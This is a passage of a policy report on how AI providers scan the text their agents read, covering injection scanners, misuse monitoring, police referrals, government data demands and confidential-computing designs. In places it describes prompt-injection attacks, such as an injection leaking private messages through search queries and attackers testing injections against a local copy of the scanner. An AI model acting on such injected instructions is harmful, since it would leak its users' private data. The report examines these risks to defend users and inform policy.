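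CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, blames Parliament for never setting clear rules on what an AI company must do when its systems detect possible danger. Bill C-34, introduced by the government in June, would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly. The bill includes crisis intervention protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence (rdnewsnow, 2026). OpenAI has already changed its own practice, but if Canada ends up requiring more referrals, it will do so through open legislation.

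### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI has added to its misuse monitoring in steps. The table draws on its February letter and three other sources: OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) and OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*.

| When | What OpenAI introduced or announced |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Notices to parents when its systems and reviewers detect possible acute distress in a teenager |
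| February 2026 | Steps under which it would have reported the Tumbler Ridge account |
| April 2026 | A public description of its referral criteria, under which a user need not have discussed a target, a method and a time |
| July 2026 | Alerts to parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence |
| October 2026 | Automatic ending of chats that show a fixation on violence, and possible suspension of the account |
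| November 2026 | A new tool for detecting child sexual abuse material |

Each step has a sympathetic reason, and OpenAI announced them all, so users who follow its blog could know about them. But it made these decisions alone, without a court or a parliament. The scanner already looked for violence in June 2025, and since then OpenAI has mostly changed what can happen after something is flagged. A user who accepted scanning when the likely penalty was a ban might feel differently about a scan that can lead to a call to their parents or the police.

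Other restrictions apply even when a user shows no sign of bad intent. OpenAI uses behaviour and other signals to estimate whether a user is under 18. ChatGPT will stop giving practical information about weapons to users it classes as teenagers, even when the question looks harmless. An adult wrongly classed as a teenager can prove their age through an outside company, Persona.

On 30 October OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. In *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, Rijo (2026) points out that the company's post leaves out which countries and agencies received the referrals, how many involved threats to particular people, and how many led to arrests. It also gives no figure for earlier quarters and no number of users or conversations for comparison.

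OpenAI says the referrals help disrupt violent plots, and links to two news reports. One describes a farmer in Brazil who allegedly spent two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. The police therefore detained him around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made this referral before the quarter that its figure covers. The other report concerns a cyberstalking case in Florida.

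If the accusation in Brazil is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. But the farmer denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. That would be a serious omission, because without the replies investigators may not be able to tell a plan from a story that ChatGPT was helping him write.

The 200 police referrals are few compared with OpenAI's reports of child abuse material. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. The quarterly average was about 300 times the number of police referrals in the third quarter. American law requires companies to report such material when they find it, whereas OpenAI sets its own threshold for referring violence to the police. The low number of referrals might mean that its reviewers are careful, or that its scanners miss most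 dangerous conversations.

OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and another every six months. It has not committed to reporting referrals by country or the number of banned accounts. Outside scrutiny is also slow. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but the company has asked a court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

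### Who reads flagged text, and how long it lasts

When OpenAI's misuse systems flag a conversation, trained staff assess it. They can look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, so they may see much more than the sentence that caused the flag. OpenAI has a reasonable argument for this, since automated systems often miss intent and a reviewer without context would make more mistakes. It says it limits what reviewers can access and holds them to confidentiality rules.

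The company's description leaves out how long it keeps flagged text and whether it trains classifiers on that text. The company says its systems analyse "user content", without explaining whether that includes tool outputs. This matters much more for an agent than for a chatbot, because a chatbot's user types most of the text it reads. If an agent opens an email in which a former partner threatens to kill the user, a misuse classifier that treats the whole context as the user's own words might flag the victim. A human reviewer would probably notice the mistake, but only after reading the victim's email.

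Anthropic has been more specific about retention. Its 2025 rules let it keep conversations for up to two years if its classifiers flagged them as violating its usage policy, and keep the classifiers' scores for up to seven. A provider may delete ordinary text within weeks. Anthropic also said in 2025 that it didn't train models on raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copied it into the conversation. Because these rules covered misuse and training, they don't establish whether Anthropic keeps the results of Claude Code's probe, which looks for attacks on the user.

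### Is injection scanning separate from misuse monitoring?

Supporters of injection scanning can fairly say that all this concerns a different system. An injection scanner looks for text that someone else wrote to harm the user, and the provider can run it without connecting it to the staff who ban accounts and call the police. The usual responses to a flag, such as warning the agent or withholding an email from it, don't require anyone to investigate the user, and no provider has publicly described an injection flag that led to a police referral.

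The providers also present the two activities separately. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), on its always-on agents, lists among its protections for users a separate check before the agents act. The account of staff review and police referrals appears in a different document. This is weak evidence that the activities are separate, because systems described in two documents can still share a database.

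In the one known overlap between protecting users and investigating them, OpenAI treats an injection as evidence against the account holder when it looks for attackers who rehearse on its platform. This still serves the scanner's purpose because it protects other users from the finished attack. But a security researcher who tests their own agent produces much the same pattern and could lose their account.

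Neither the overlap nor anything else providers have published shows that they use the results of injection scanning to look for violence or other crimes. This is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders would have trouble detecting such use. BT's customers couldn't tell a blocked page from a missing one, and an agent's user would see even less if the provider copied a verdict from one internal system to another.

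A provider that wanted to search for violent plans would have little reason to repurpose its injection classifier, since its misuse classifiers are better suited to that. The greater risk is that once the provider has built a checkpoint for everything the injection scanner reads, it can run its misuse classifiers there too. A misuse system may mainly examine what people type to the model, while an injection scanner has to read their incoming mail, their files and the output of their commands.

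Providers could make this much easier to check by publishing the categories they search for in tool outputs, with the date of every change, and by letting an outside auditor confirm that injection verdicts don't reach the staff who investigate users. Publishing the changes would also force providers to defend each new category to their customers. A court could still order them to add one, as the High Court did with BT.

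## What can governments obtain or require?

Governments can order a company to look for something new, as the High Court did when it made BT use its filter against Newzbin. They can also demand records that a provider already holds, and order it to keep records it would otherwise delete. In the publicly known criminal cases involving AI users, investigators have relied on stored records or on the suspects' own devices, so what a provider stores currently matters more to most users than what it scans for.

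### Demands for stored records

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets out what investigators need. The requirements become stricter as the records become more revealing:

- A subpoena, which often doesn't need a judge's approval, gets basic account details such as a name and payment method.
- A court order gets further records about the account, such as whom the user emailed and when. Investigators have to give a judge specific facts showing that the records are relevant.
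- A warrant gets the content of communications. A judge must find probable cause to believe that the search will produce evidence of a crime.

Pell and Salgado (2026) note in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* that, under some readings of the Act, the government needs no warrant for content that is more than 180 days old or that the user has already opened. But in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a warrant for stored email, and large technology companies have generally insisted on one since.

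Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the same rule should cover what people type to an AI model and the model's replies. Courts have treated exchanges between a person and a website as electronic communications for more than twenty years, even though no human is at the other end. OpenAI's policy is to disclose content only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has a vaguer policy that also mentions subpoenas and court orders.

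The main argument against requiring a warrant is the third-party doctrine, which holds that people can't reasonably expect privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied it to a customer's bank records in 1976. Applied broadly, it would leave everything an agent sends to its provider without constitutional protection. The Court made an exception in 2018 for records of a phone's location. As of May 2026, no federal court appeared to have decided whether chatbot histories should also be an exception, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026).

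In June 2026, the Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine further in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police had obtained two hours of location data from Google to find out who was near a bank robbery. The Court rejected the government's argument that users had given up their privacy by letting Google record their movements, holding that people don't share private information "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". It also compared the location records to emails, documents and calendars, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them. That comparison fits an agent even better than a chatbot, since an agent's context may consist largely of such material.

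*Chatrie*, however, concerns location. Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, think it supports a privacy claim over chat logs but doesn't establish one, and they would base the claim mainly on *Warshak*. State courts disagree about Google searches, the nearest equivalent to chat logs. Colorado's supreme court has recognised a privacy interest in them under the state's constitution, while Pennsylvania's, as Fallon reports, held before *Chatrie* that users generally have none.

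### The known warrants

In September 2025 federal investigators obtained a warrant to find a ChatGPT user whose name they didn't know. The suspect in a child exploitation case had told an undercover agent that he asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, and had shared the answer. The warrant used that exchange to identify the account and ordered OpenAI to disclose the user's name, login details and internet addresses, along with other records for April 2025.

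Lawyers call this a reverse search because it starts with text and looks for the person who entered it. This one sought a single user, but Pfefferkorn points out that a company that can find one account by its prompt can probably list every account that entered the same prompt. OpenAI's policy would forbid handing over such a list, since it requires that a demand identify the accounts unambiguously.

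Reverse searches can spread quickly once a company starts to comply. Google received its first warrant for all phones near a crime scene in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. These warrants eventually made up over a quarter of all the warrants it received in the United States. In July 2025 Google moved the location records onto users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. The Supreme Court didn't decide in *Chatrie* whether these warrants are lawful, so it is also unsettled whether a judge may order an AI company to name everyone who asked about a certain subject.

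The other known demands concerned people whom investigators had already identified. The FBI used a warrant to obtain a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI. Inner City Press (2026) reported that in June 2026, lawyers for a Mr. Kim, charged with securities fraud in Manhattan, objected that a warrant for his ChatGPT records would expose his communications with them. The judge told OpenAI to wait, then refused to quash the warrant but allowed Kim to claim privilege over particular items later.

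Investigators can sometimes obtain a user's AI conversations without going to the provider. In another Manhattan fraud case, agents found the defendant's conversations with Claude among the material they seized from his home, and a judge ruled that the conversations were not privileged, according to Akin's *Court Finds AI Platform Communications Not Protected by Privilege* (2026).

### How many requests the companies receive

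OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests. The table gives OpenAI's figures for late 2024, late 2025 and early 2026, and Anthropic's for early and late 2025.

| Company and period | Requests for account details | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
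| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

These numbers are small for a company with more than a billion weekly users, but government requests to OpenAI for user content grew elevenfold in eighteen months. Warrants requiring Google to provide location data grew by about the same factor between 2018 and 2020.

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content, covering 84 accounts, and one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic complied with both of its requests for content, which covered eight accounts, and with seven of the 20 requests for account details.

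Anthropic's table leaves out national security demands. The company reports those separately, a year late and only as a range, which was 0 to 99 for 2024. Users may also never hear about a demand. Anthropic says it notifies them unless it believes the law forbids this or there is an emergency, but a court can order it to keep a demand secret. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Digital Sneak and Peek* says these secrecy orders can cover conversations with chatbots, can last indefinitely, and often rest on boilerplate justifications.

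### What an agent's records contain

If a provider logs an agent's context, a government with a warrant can obtain text that the user never looked at, such as the newsletters and advertisements in the electricity bill example.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that agents connected to email, workplace messaging or a browser may have access to private communications, browsing history, screenshots and login credentials, and that users may not know how much the agents can see. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) reports his warning in its account of discussions that the Global Network Initiative, an organisation of companies, academics and civil society groups concerned with privacy and free expression, held with its members and outside experts.

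Investigators could already get much of this data elsewhere, but often with more trouble. To read the files on a laptop, they usually have to take the laptop, which its owner will notice. If a coding agent has sent those files to its provider, investigators can serve a warrant on the provider, possibly with a secrecy order. The provider may also have the readable text of an end-to-end encrypted chat if an agent has summarised it.

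The people who wrote to the user have even less protection. American courts have generally held that a sender's expectation of privacy in a letter or email ends on delivery. If police get a message from the recipient's AI provider, the sender may have no standing to object and probably won't find out.

Agents also make it easier to lose legal privilege by accident. Suarez and Mieczkowski warn that a client who pastes privileged material into a chatbot may waive the privilege. An agent told to "sort out my inbox" could send a lawyer's advice to its provider without the client choosing to share that email. Courts may treat this differently from deliberate pasting, but they have not settled the question.

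O'Shaughnessy stressed that disclosure of this material depends on whether the provider retains it and can link it to a user. The participants acknowledged that companies have reasons to retain data, including accuracy, personalisation and safety work, and that these conflict with keeping as little as possible.

### Orders to keep records

American agencies don't need a judge's approval to make a provider preserve an account. Under section 2703(f) of the Stored Communications Act, the provider makes a copy and holds it for 90 days, plus another 90 if the agency renews its request, while the agency seeks a warrant or other legal authority to obtain it. Anthropic received seven such requests, covering 29 accounts, in the second half of 2025. The American Civil Liberties Union argues in *The Government Cannot Force E-mail Companies to Copy and Save Your Account* that this lets the government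 have private messages copied without showing any grounds for suspicion.

A preservation request covers named accounts, but a court order in a private lawsuit can cover far more. In May 2025, in a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times and other publishers, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, in case they contained evidence.

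*How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025), OpenAI's public response, says that OpenAI normally removes deleted chats, and the text that developers send through its programming interface, within 30 days. The order required OpenAI to keep them indefinitely for users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and for most developers. It didn't affect the Enterprise and Edu versions, or developers with zero data retention contracts, whose text OpenAI never stored.

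OpenAI objected that the order overrode its privacy commitments to people not involved in the lawsuit. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. This may well be true of a few users, but OpenAI had to keep everyone else's deleted chats too.

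The duty to keep new data lasted until 26 September 2025. The two sides agreed to end it, and the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) recorded the terms in October. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already preserved, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving logs for accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains that the publishers had listed.

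OpenAI says that only a small, audited legal and security team can open the preserved data. That protects users from curious employees, but a company's internal rules don't prevent a court from ordering disclosure. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026) reports that, in a separate dispute in the same litigation, Stein ruled that OpenAI had to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI has complied. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the newspaper first asked for 1.4 billion conversations.

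The publishers wanted evidence about copyright, and the government wasn't a party. But police can use a warrant to obtain data regardless of why a company keeps it. For more than four months, a user who deleted a chat could not rely on OpenAI's 30-day limit to keep it from the police.

### Orders to scan in the United States

American law makes it hard to compel a provider to scan. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government and its agents, but not by private companies acting on their own initiative. If a statute required every provider to search its users' text for evidence of crimes, the providers might count as government agents. Each scan would then be a government search, usually without a warrant, and judges could exclude what it found as evidence.

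Much of the argument starts from *United States v. Ackerman*, in which AOL's automatic filter recognised one of four images attached to Walter Ackerman's email as child sexual abuse material. AOL blocked the email, closed his account and sent a report to NCMEC. An NCMEC analyst opened the email and looked at all four attachments without a warrant.

In *United States v. Ackerman* (Gorsuch, 2016), the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC was a governmental entity or agent, partly because of its special legal duties and powers, such as running the national tip line. The court also found that NCMEC had searched further than AOL, which had only matched one image.

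The appeals court's ruling in *Ackerman* concerned NCMEC and did not make AOL a government agent, though it is sometimes cited as if it had. The trial court had found that AOL was acting privately, as the Tenth Circuit (2020) noted when the case returned. Later defendants have argued that the companies themselves acted for the government. One told the Tenth Circuit (2025) that Microsoft and a chat service had done so by scanning his images with PhotoDNA. Courts have generally rejected this argument when the company chose to scan for its own reasons.

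Congress has deliberately left companies to choose whether to search for child abuse material. The statute requires them to report any they discover but explicitly does not require them to search for it. A scanning mandate could weaken the prosecutions it was meant to support.

Courts might be more likely to uphold a law requiring scans for prompt injection. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests that private railways carried out under federal rules as government searches, but allowed them without warrants because their purpose was safety. Injection scanning also has a safety purpose, but that justification would weaken if the results went to the police. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Court ruled against a public hospital that tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave the results to police without the patients'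 consent.

These limits are less reassuring in national security cases, where courts can issue secret orders. Reuters reported in October 2016 that Yahoo had searched all its users' incoming email in 2015 on behalf of American intelligence. The New York Times then reported that a secret court had ordered Yahoo to look for a digital signature linked to a terrorist organisation, and that Yahoo had done so by adapting its filter for spam and child abuse images. Yahoo called the Reuters story misleading and said that the scanning it described did not exist on its systems. If these reports are right, this is the closest precedent for what critics of injection scanning fear, because a government used a filter that protected users to search their mail for something else.

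### British notices

Under the UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to be able to help with future warrants. This can include being able to remove encryption the company itself applied. A judicial commissioner must approve the notice, and agencies still need a separate warrant to get anyone's data. The company needs the minister's permission to reveal that it has received a notice.

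Apple received such a notice in January 2025. The Washington Post revealed it the next month, reporting that Britain wanted access to encrypted iCloud backups anywhere in the world. In response, Apple stopped offering new UK customers its optional end-to-end encryption for backups. In August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the Financial Times reported a second notice, limited to British users.

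The Act covers telecommunications operators, which it defines so broadly that a company hosting an agent could plausibly be one. A notice might then require the company to remain able to supply an agent's context in readable form. The notice wouldn't by itself authorise a search through everyone's text. The Online Safety Act's separate power to require scanning has narrower targets and is less secret.

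Secrecy would also undermine the safeguard of publishing what a scanner looks for. If a notice changed what a provider did with its users' text, the provider might not be allowed to say so, and nobody outside the company would know that its published list of categories was out of date.

### European confidentiality rules

The EU's ePrivacy Directive generally forbids intercepting, storing or monitoring users' communications without their consent, although national law can make limited exceptions. This is why companies that scan private messages in Europe need the temporary exemption. It is less clear whether the directive covers an agent, because its rules on messaging services concern exchanges between people. A request to an agent goes to software, and the emails the agent reads have already arrived. The EU's general data protection law applies to personal data whether or not the directive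 does.

The Digital Services Act is more directly useful against compelled scanning because it forbids governments from placing hosting services and other intermediaries under a general duty to monitor what they store or transmit. Not every AI product is an intermediary, but Anthropic (2026) publishes reports under the Act for certain features of Claude.ai, so it accepts that the law covers part of its service.

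Since August 2026, courts in most EU countries have been able to order a provider in another member state to hand over stored content directly, normally within ten days, if the crime is serious enough. The rules cover services for which storing users' data is a defining feature. An agent that stores months of work seems more likely to be covered than one that deletes everything after each task.

### What a scanner adds

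Supporters of scanning can fairly reply that these powers apply to any company that holds readable text. Police can ask the email company for the emails and the storage company for the files. If an AI provider keeps its agents' contexts, police can get them with a warrant whether or not a classifier has scanned them. When police demand data about one named suspect, a scanner's verdicts would probably add little to what they obtain.

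Classifier labels matter more when the government doesn't yet have a suspect. Without labels, a company asked to find everyone whose agent read a certain kind of text would have to search all its logs. If a classifier has already labelled the logs, the company can look up the accounts with that label. Providers already make many such judgements. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, and a classifier for previously unknown abuse images led to 2,018 of its reports to NCMEC.

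Injection verdicts are less sensitive than these, because they mostly describe what a stranger wrote. But if an opposition group's website contains a line that the scanner flags, and the provider records which users' agents read it, that record is a partial list of the site's readers, and a government could ask for it.

Providers can also keep a scanner's verdicts after deleting the text, as Anthropic can with its misuse scores. A score without the text is poor evidence because nobody can check whether the classifier was right, but it could still give investigators a reason to look at someone.

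Scanning might weaken the legal protection of the scanned text. The court in *Warshak* suggested that a customer might lose a reasonable expectation of privacy if the provider said it intended to "audit, inspect, and monitor" their email. A prosecutor could quote that against someone who had accepted a provider's scanning terms. *Chatrie* makes the argument harder to win, because the Court protected customers' location records even though Google used those records to improve its own apps.

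As with BT's filter, a provider that already runs a scanner could also find it harder to refuse an order to search for something else. Anything the scanner flagged by mistake would then reach the government as a lead.

A provider that deletes each injection verdict as soon as it has warned the agent has no old verdicts to hand over and no list of readers to search. Deleting verdicts wouldn't stop a government from ordering the provider to start keeping them, or to run a different classifier on future text.

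## Can text be scanned without the provider learning or keeping it?

A provider can't hand over a scan result it never received or text it can't read. Several designs would protect an agent from injections while giving the provider less information. They differ in cost and in whether outsiders could tell if the provider stopped following them.

### A classifier on the user's device

If the scanner runs on the user's machine, the provider doesn't receive its verdicts. Current detectors are small enough for this. The fifteen that Liu tested have between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The best one on agents' text, from Horizon-Labs, has 308 million, which would take up about 600 megabytes at two bytes each. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 model has 71 million and raised fewer false alarms than Prismor, which is about twenty times its size.

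Meta reports that the smaller Prompt Guard 2 model takes about 19 milliseconds to scan 512 tokens on a data-centre graphics chip, and the larger one about 92. The smaller model would therefore scan a 10,000-token document in about 0.4 seconds. A laptop would be slower, but an agent often waits several seconds for each reply from its main model anyway.

Pydantic's *Prompt Injection Defender* is a local scanner for developers who build agents in Python. It checks what each tool returns before the model receives it, using fixed patterns and, if the developer turns it on, a small classifier. By default it only reports what it finds, but the developer can have it replace high-risk text with a short notice. When it flags text, it logs which patterns matched but not the text itself. It can't check tools that run on the provider's servers, such as hosted web search, and it doesn't look inside images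 or attached documents.

Local scanning has security drawbacks because attackers can test their attacks on their own copy of the scanner without the provider seeing, and every device has to download an update before it can catch a new attack. If the agent's model runs in the cloud, the provider doesn't see a local scan's verdicts but still receives the text it lets through.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

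Confidential computing is meant to keep the text from the provider even when the model runs on a server. The server's processor isolates the data from the people who operate the machine. It also signs a measurement, a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it has loaded, so that a user's device can check the software before sending anything, a process called attestation.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes such a system for requests that are too demanding for a phone:

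1. The phone leaves the user's identity out of the request. It attaches a single-use credential, which proves that the request is legitimate without saying whose it is, and sends it through another company's relay to hide the phone's internet address.
2. Apple's system proposes a few servers. The phone compares each server's measurement with a public log of Apple's releases, and encrypts the request so that only servers running a listed release can open it.
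3. One of the servers decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. Apple's staff can't log in to the server, and only logs and statistics that Apple specified in advance can leave it.

Apple can't remove a release from the log without detection, and it promises to publish the software itself within 90 days. Researchers can inspect a release, check the log's consistency and run the release on a Mac, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024). This lets them find out what a release does with users' text, and each phone checks that the server is running a release from the log.

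In June 2026 Apple announced that it was extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, on NVIDIA and Intel hardware, for its most demanding work, including agents that use tools. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that attestation in those data centres relies on at least two independent vendors wherever a compromised component could leak user data. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

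### Meta's Private Processing

Meta built a similar system for AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), Fastly runs the relay and Cloudflare keeps the log of software. If users turn on reporting, they can also export a report of what their phone sent and which software processed it.

Some of the models in this system classify their inputs. Meta designed the system so that the company can't see the results or the amount of traffic to and from a classifier, which might reveal the results. An injection scanner built this way could warn the agent without revealing anything to the provider.

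However, outsiders can't inspect everything. Meta releases the programs to eligible researchers but keeps the models and their standing instructions private and logs only their fingerprints. If Meta retrained a classifier to look for something else, researchers would see that the model had changed but not how.

The text is also protected only while it stays inside the protected system. Meta's main defence against injection is that the features don't share data with anyone else. But when the AI searches the web, it sends its queries to Meta and a search company in readable form. Meta allows up to five queries per request, each up to 100 characters long, so an injection that controlled them could leak 500 characters of private messages per request, enough for several passwords. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity to the queries, and users can read them or turn web search off. An agent that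 sends email and pays bills could leak text in many more ways.

### When attestation passes and data still leaks

Before Meta launched the system, the security company Trail of Bits audited it and found 28 problems, eight of them serious. In one, the server loaded a settings file after the processor had taken its measurement. An insider at Meta could have used the file to load a program that copied every message, and users' phones would still have accepted the server as genuine. Another flaw would have let an attacker who broke into one server reuse its credentials indefinitely on a fake server. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that Meta fixed 16 of the problems fully and four partly before launch, and left eight minor ones unfixed.

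The auditors blamed these problems on the implementation and thought the approach itself was sound. Other researchers have since broken some of the hardware it depends on. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract the secret from which the first generation of AMD chips with this protection derives its signing keys. Someone who controls such a machine can forge an attestation for any version of the chip's firmware.

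Newer chips are vulnerable to physical attack. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used second-hand parts to build a device for under $1,000 that records the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract Intel's attestation keys, and could then pass NVIDIA's check while running the work without protection. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix because its technology is not meant to stop physical attacks.

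This is a serious gap for users who worry about the provider, because the provider or its cloud company physically controls the machines. Apple and Meta keep logs of the hardware they authorise, which make it harder for an outsider to pass off a rigged machine as theirs but protect less against an operator who tampers with a listed machine. The two companies also make it hard to steer a particular person's requests to a particular server, so spying on one user would require compromising much of the system.

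Knodel and Fábrega conclude that protected hardware doesn't meet the standard of end-to-end encryption but is a substantial improvement on ordinary processing of readable text. Agent providers normally process text in that ordinary way, so protected hardware would clearly benefit most users of hosted agents. Fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on text without decrypting it, would meet the end-to-end standard, but Knodel and Fábrega consider it far too slow for large models.

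### What protected hardware costs

Estimates of the slowdown from confidential computing vary. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, found that users waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token of a reply. Their raw figures show total output falling by 15% to 17%. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a loss of 4% to 8% on the same kind of chip.

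*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a performance loss on these newer chips of 1% to 3% with careful configuration and 30% to 40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential computing company, so the low figure needs independent confirmation. If it holds, running costs are a weak reason for a large provider to avoid confidential computing. Engineering is probably the bigger expense, since staff can't log in to a broken server to find out what went wrong.

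### Scanning without keeping anything

A provider can also scan text in ordinary memory, warn the agent, and then delete the text and the verdict. This costs almost nothing to run and leaves no archive for hackers or the police to obtain. However, the provider can still read the text while processing it. Deletion also removes the records the provider would need to investigate complaints, learn from missed attacks or catch attackers who test their methods on its platform.

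It could recover some of this by keeping only totals, such as the number of flags each day. A sudden jump might reveal a broken classifier or a new attack. Meta's protected servers already export numerical counters, though Meta doesn't say that any of them count injections.

A total can still expose someone if it covers very few people. If only one employee at a firm uses an agent, the firm's daily total of flags is that employee's record. Differential privacy addresses this by adding random noise to the total. If each user can add at most one to the total, the provider can use noise with a typical size of 1/ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. With ε = 1, a true total of 400 might come out as 399 or 402, which is about as useful. A true total of 1 might come out as 0 or 3, so nobody could be sure whether that employee's agent had triggered a flag.

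### Zero-retention contracts

Business customers can sometimes get a written promise of deletion. OpenAI says that by default its abuse-monitoring logs may hold developers' prompts, the model's responses and classifier results for up to 30 days, or longer in some cases. Under a zero-retention agreement, it keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). One exception is images that its scanner flags as possible child abuse, which it keeps for manual review.

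Anthropic makes broader exceptions to zero retention. It may store text when needed to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers either way, so it could hold a record of how a zero-retention customer's text was classified. Mistral's terms, as quoted by the tracking service ConductAtlas, by contrast exempt zero-retention customers from abuse monitoring on its API.

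Stronger models have made these agreements harder to maintain, because some kinds of misuse show up only across many requests. In June 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of retention for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1 After Enterprise Pushback* reports that it later dropped the requirement for version 5.1 of both models. Monitoring data can now stay in the customer's own cloud account, and the customer decides who reviews what the system flags.

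In August, OpenAI previewed another approach, called Private Safety Processing. It looks for misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). According to Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models*, the customer's text stays on systems the customer controls or is encrypted with keys the customer holds.

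Both arrangements are for finding misuse, but an injection scanner could work the same way. They also weaken the argument that a provider must keep everyone's text to notice slow or scattered attacks. However, whoever defines a safety signal decides how much information it carries, and a signal that now means "possible cyberattack" could later cover other subjects. So far these are options for businesses, since someone with a personal subscription usually can't negotiate a retention contract.

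### Checking actions instead of reading everything

Checking an agent's actions requires much less text than scanning everything it reads. Before the agent pays an electricity bill, for example, the checker needs the user's request, the amount and the account number, but not the newsletters and advertisements in the same inbox. Claude Code's action classifier works roughly this way and does not receive tool outputs.

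Some actions contain private text. Before the agent sends an email, the checker may need to read the whole message, and a log of payments and searches can reveal as much about someone as their inbox. A fixed rule, such as a list of approved payees, can run on the user's device without revealing anything. Neither kind of check stops an injection that only distorts the agent's answer.

A provider that hosts the model already has the text, so limiting the text sent to the checker helps most when a different company runs the check or when the provider would otherwise log whatever the checker receives.

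### Rules for scanners on ordinary servers

Most agents will probably keep running on ordinary servers for some time, so their users depend on rules. The table compares six possible rules with current practice.

| Rule | Closest existing practice | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A public list of what the scanner looks for | Microsoft publishes the categories its misuse classifiers use | A dated list for the text that agents read |
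| Injection verdicts kept from staff who investigate users | Meta can't see classifier results in Private Processing | A similar commitment for ordinary agents |
| Notice of each flag | Gemini tells users when it leaves something out | Claude Code's probe warns the agent, not necessarily the user |
| Appeal | Google takes feedback; Microsoft's administrators can report false alarms and make exceptions | A reasoned answer for individual users |
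| Outside audit | Trail of Bits audited Private Processing; researchers can inspect Apple's releases | An audit of what providers do with injection verdicts |
| A right to refuse the scan or choose another | Claude Code users can leave auto mode; developers can add a scanner such as Pydantic's | A choice of scanner in consumer products |

The Microsoft entry in the first row covers OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft checks prompts and answers there for published categories of harm and also looks for repeated misuse. A similar published list for injection scanning would be short and would help attackers little, since they already know that providers look for injections.

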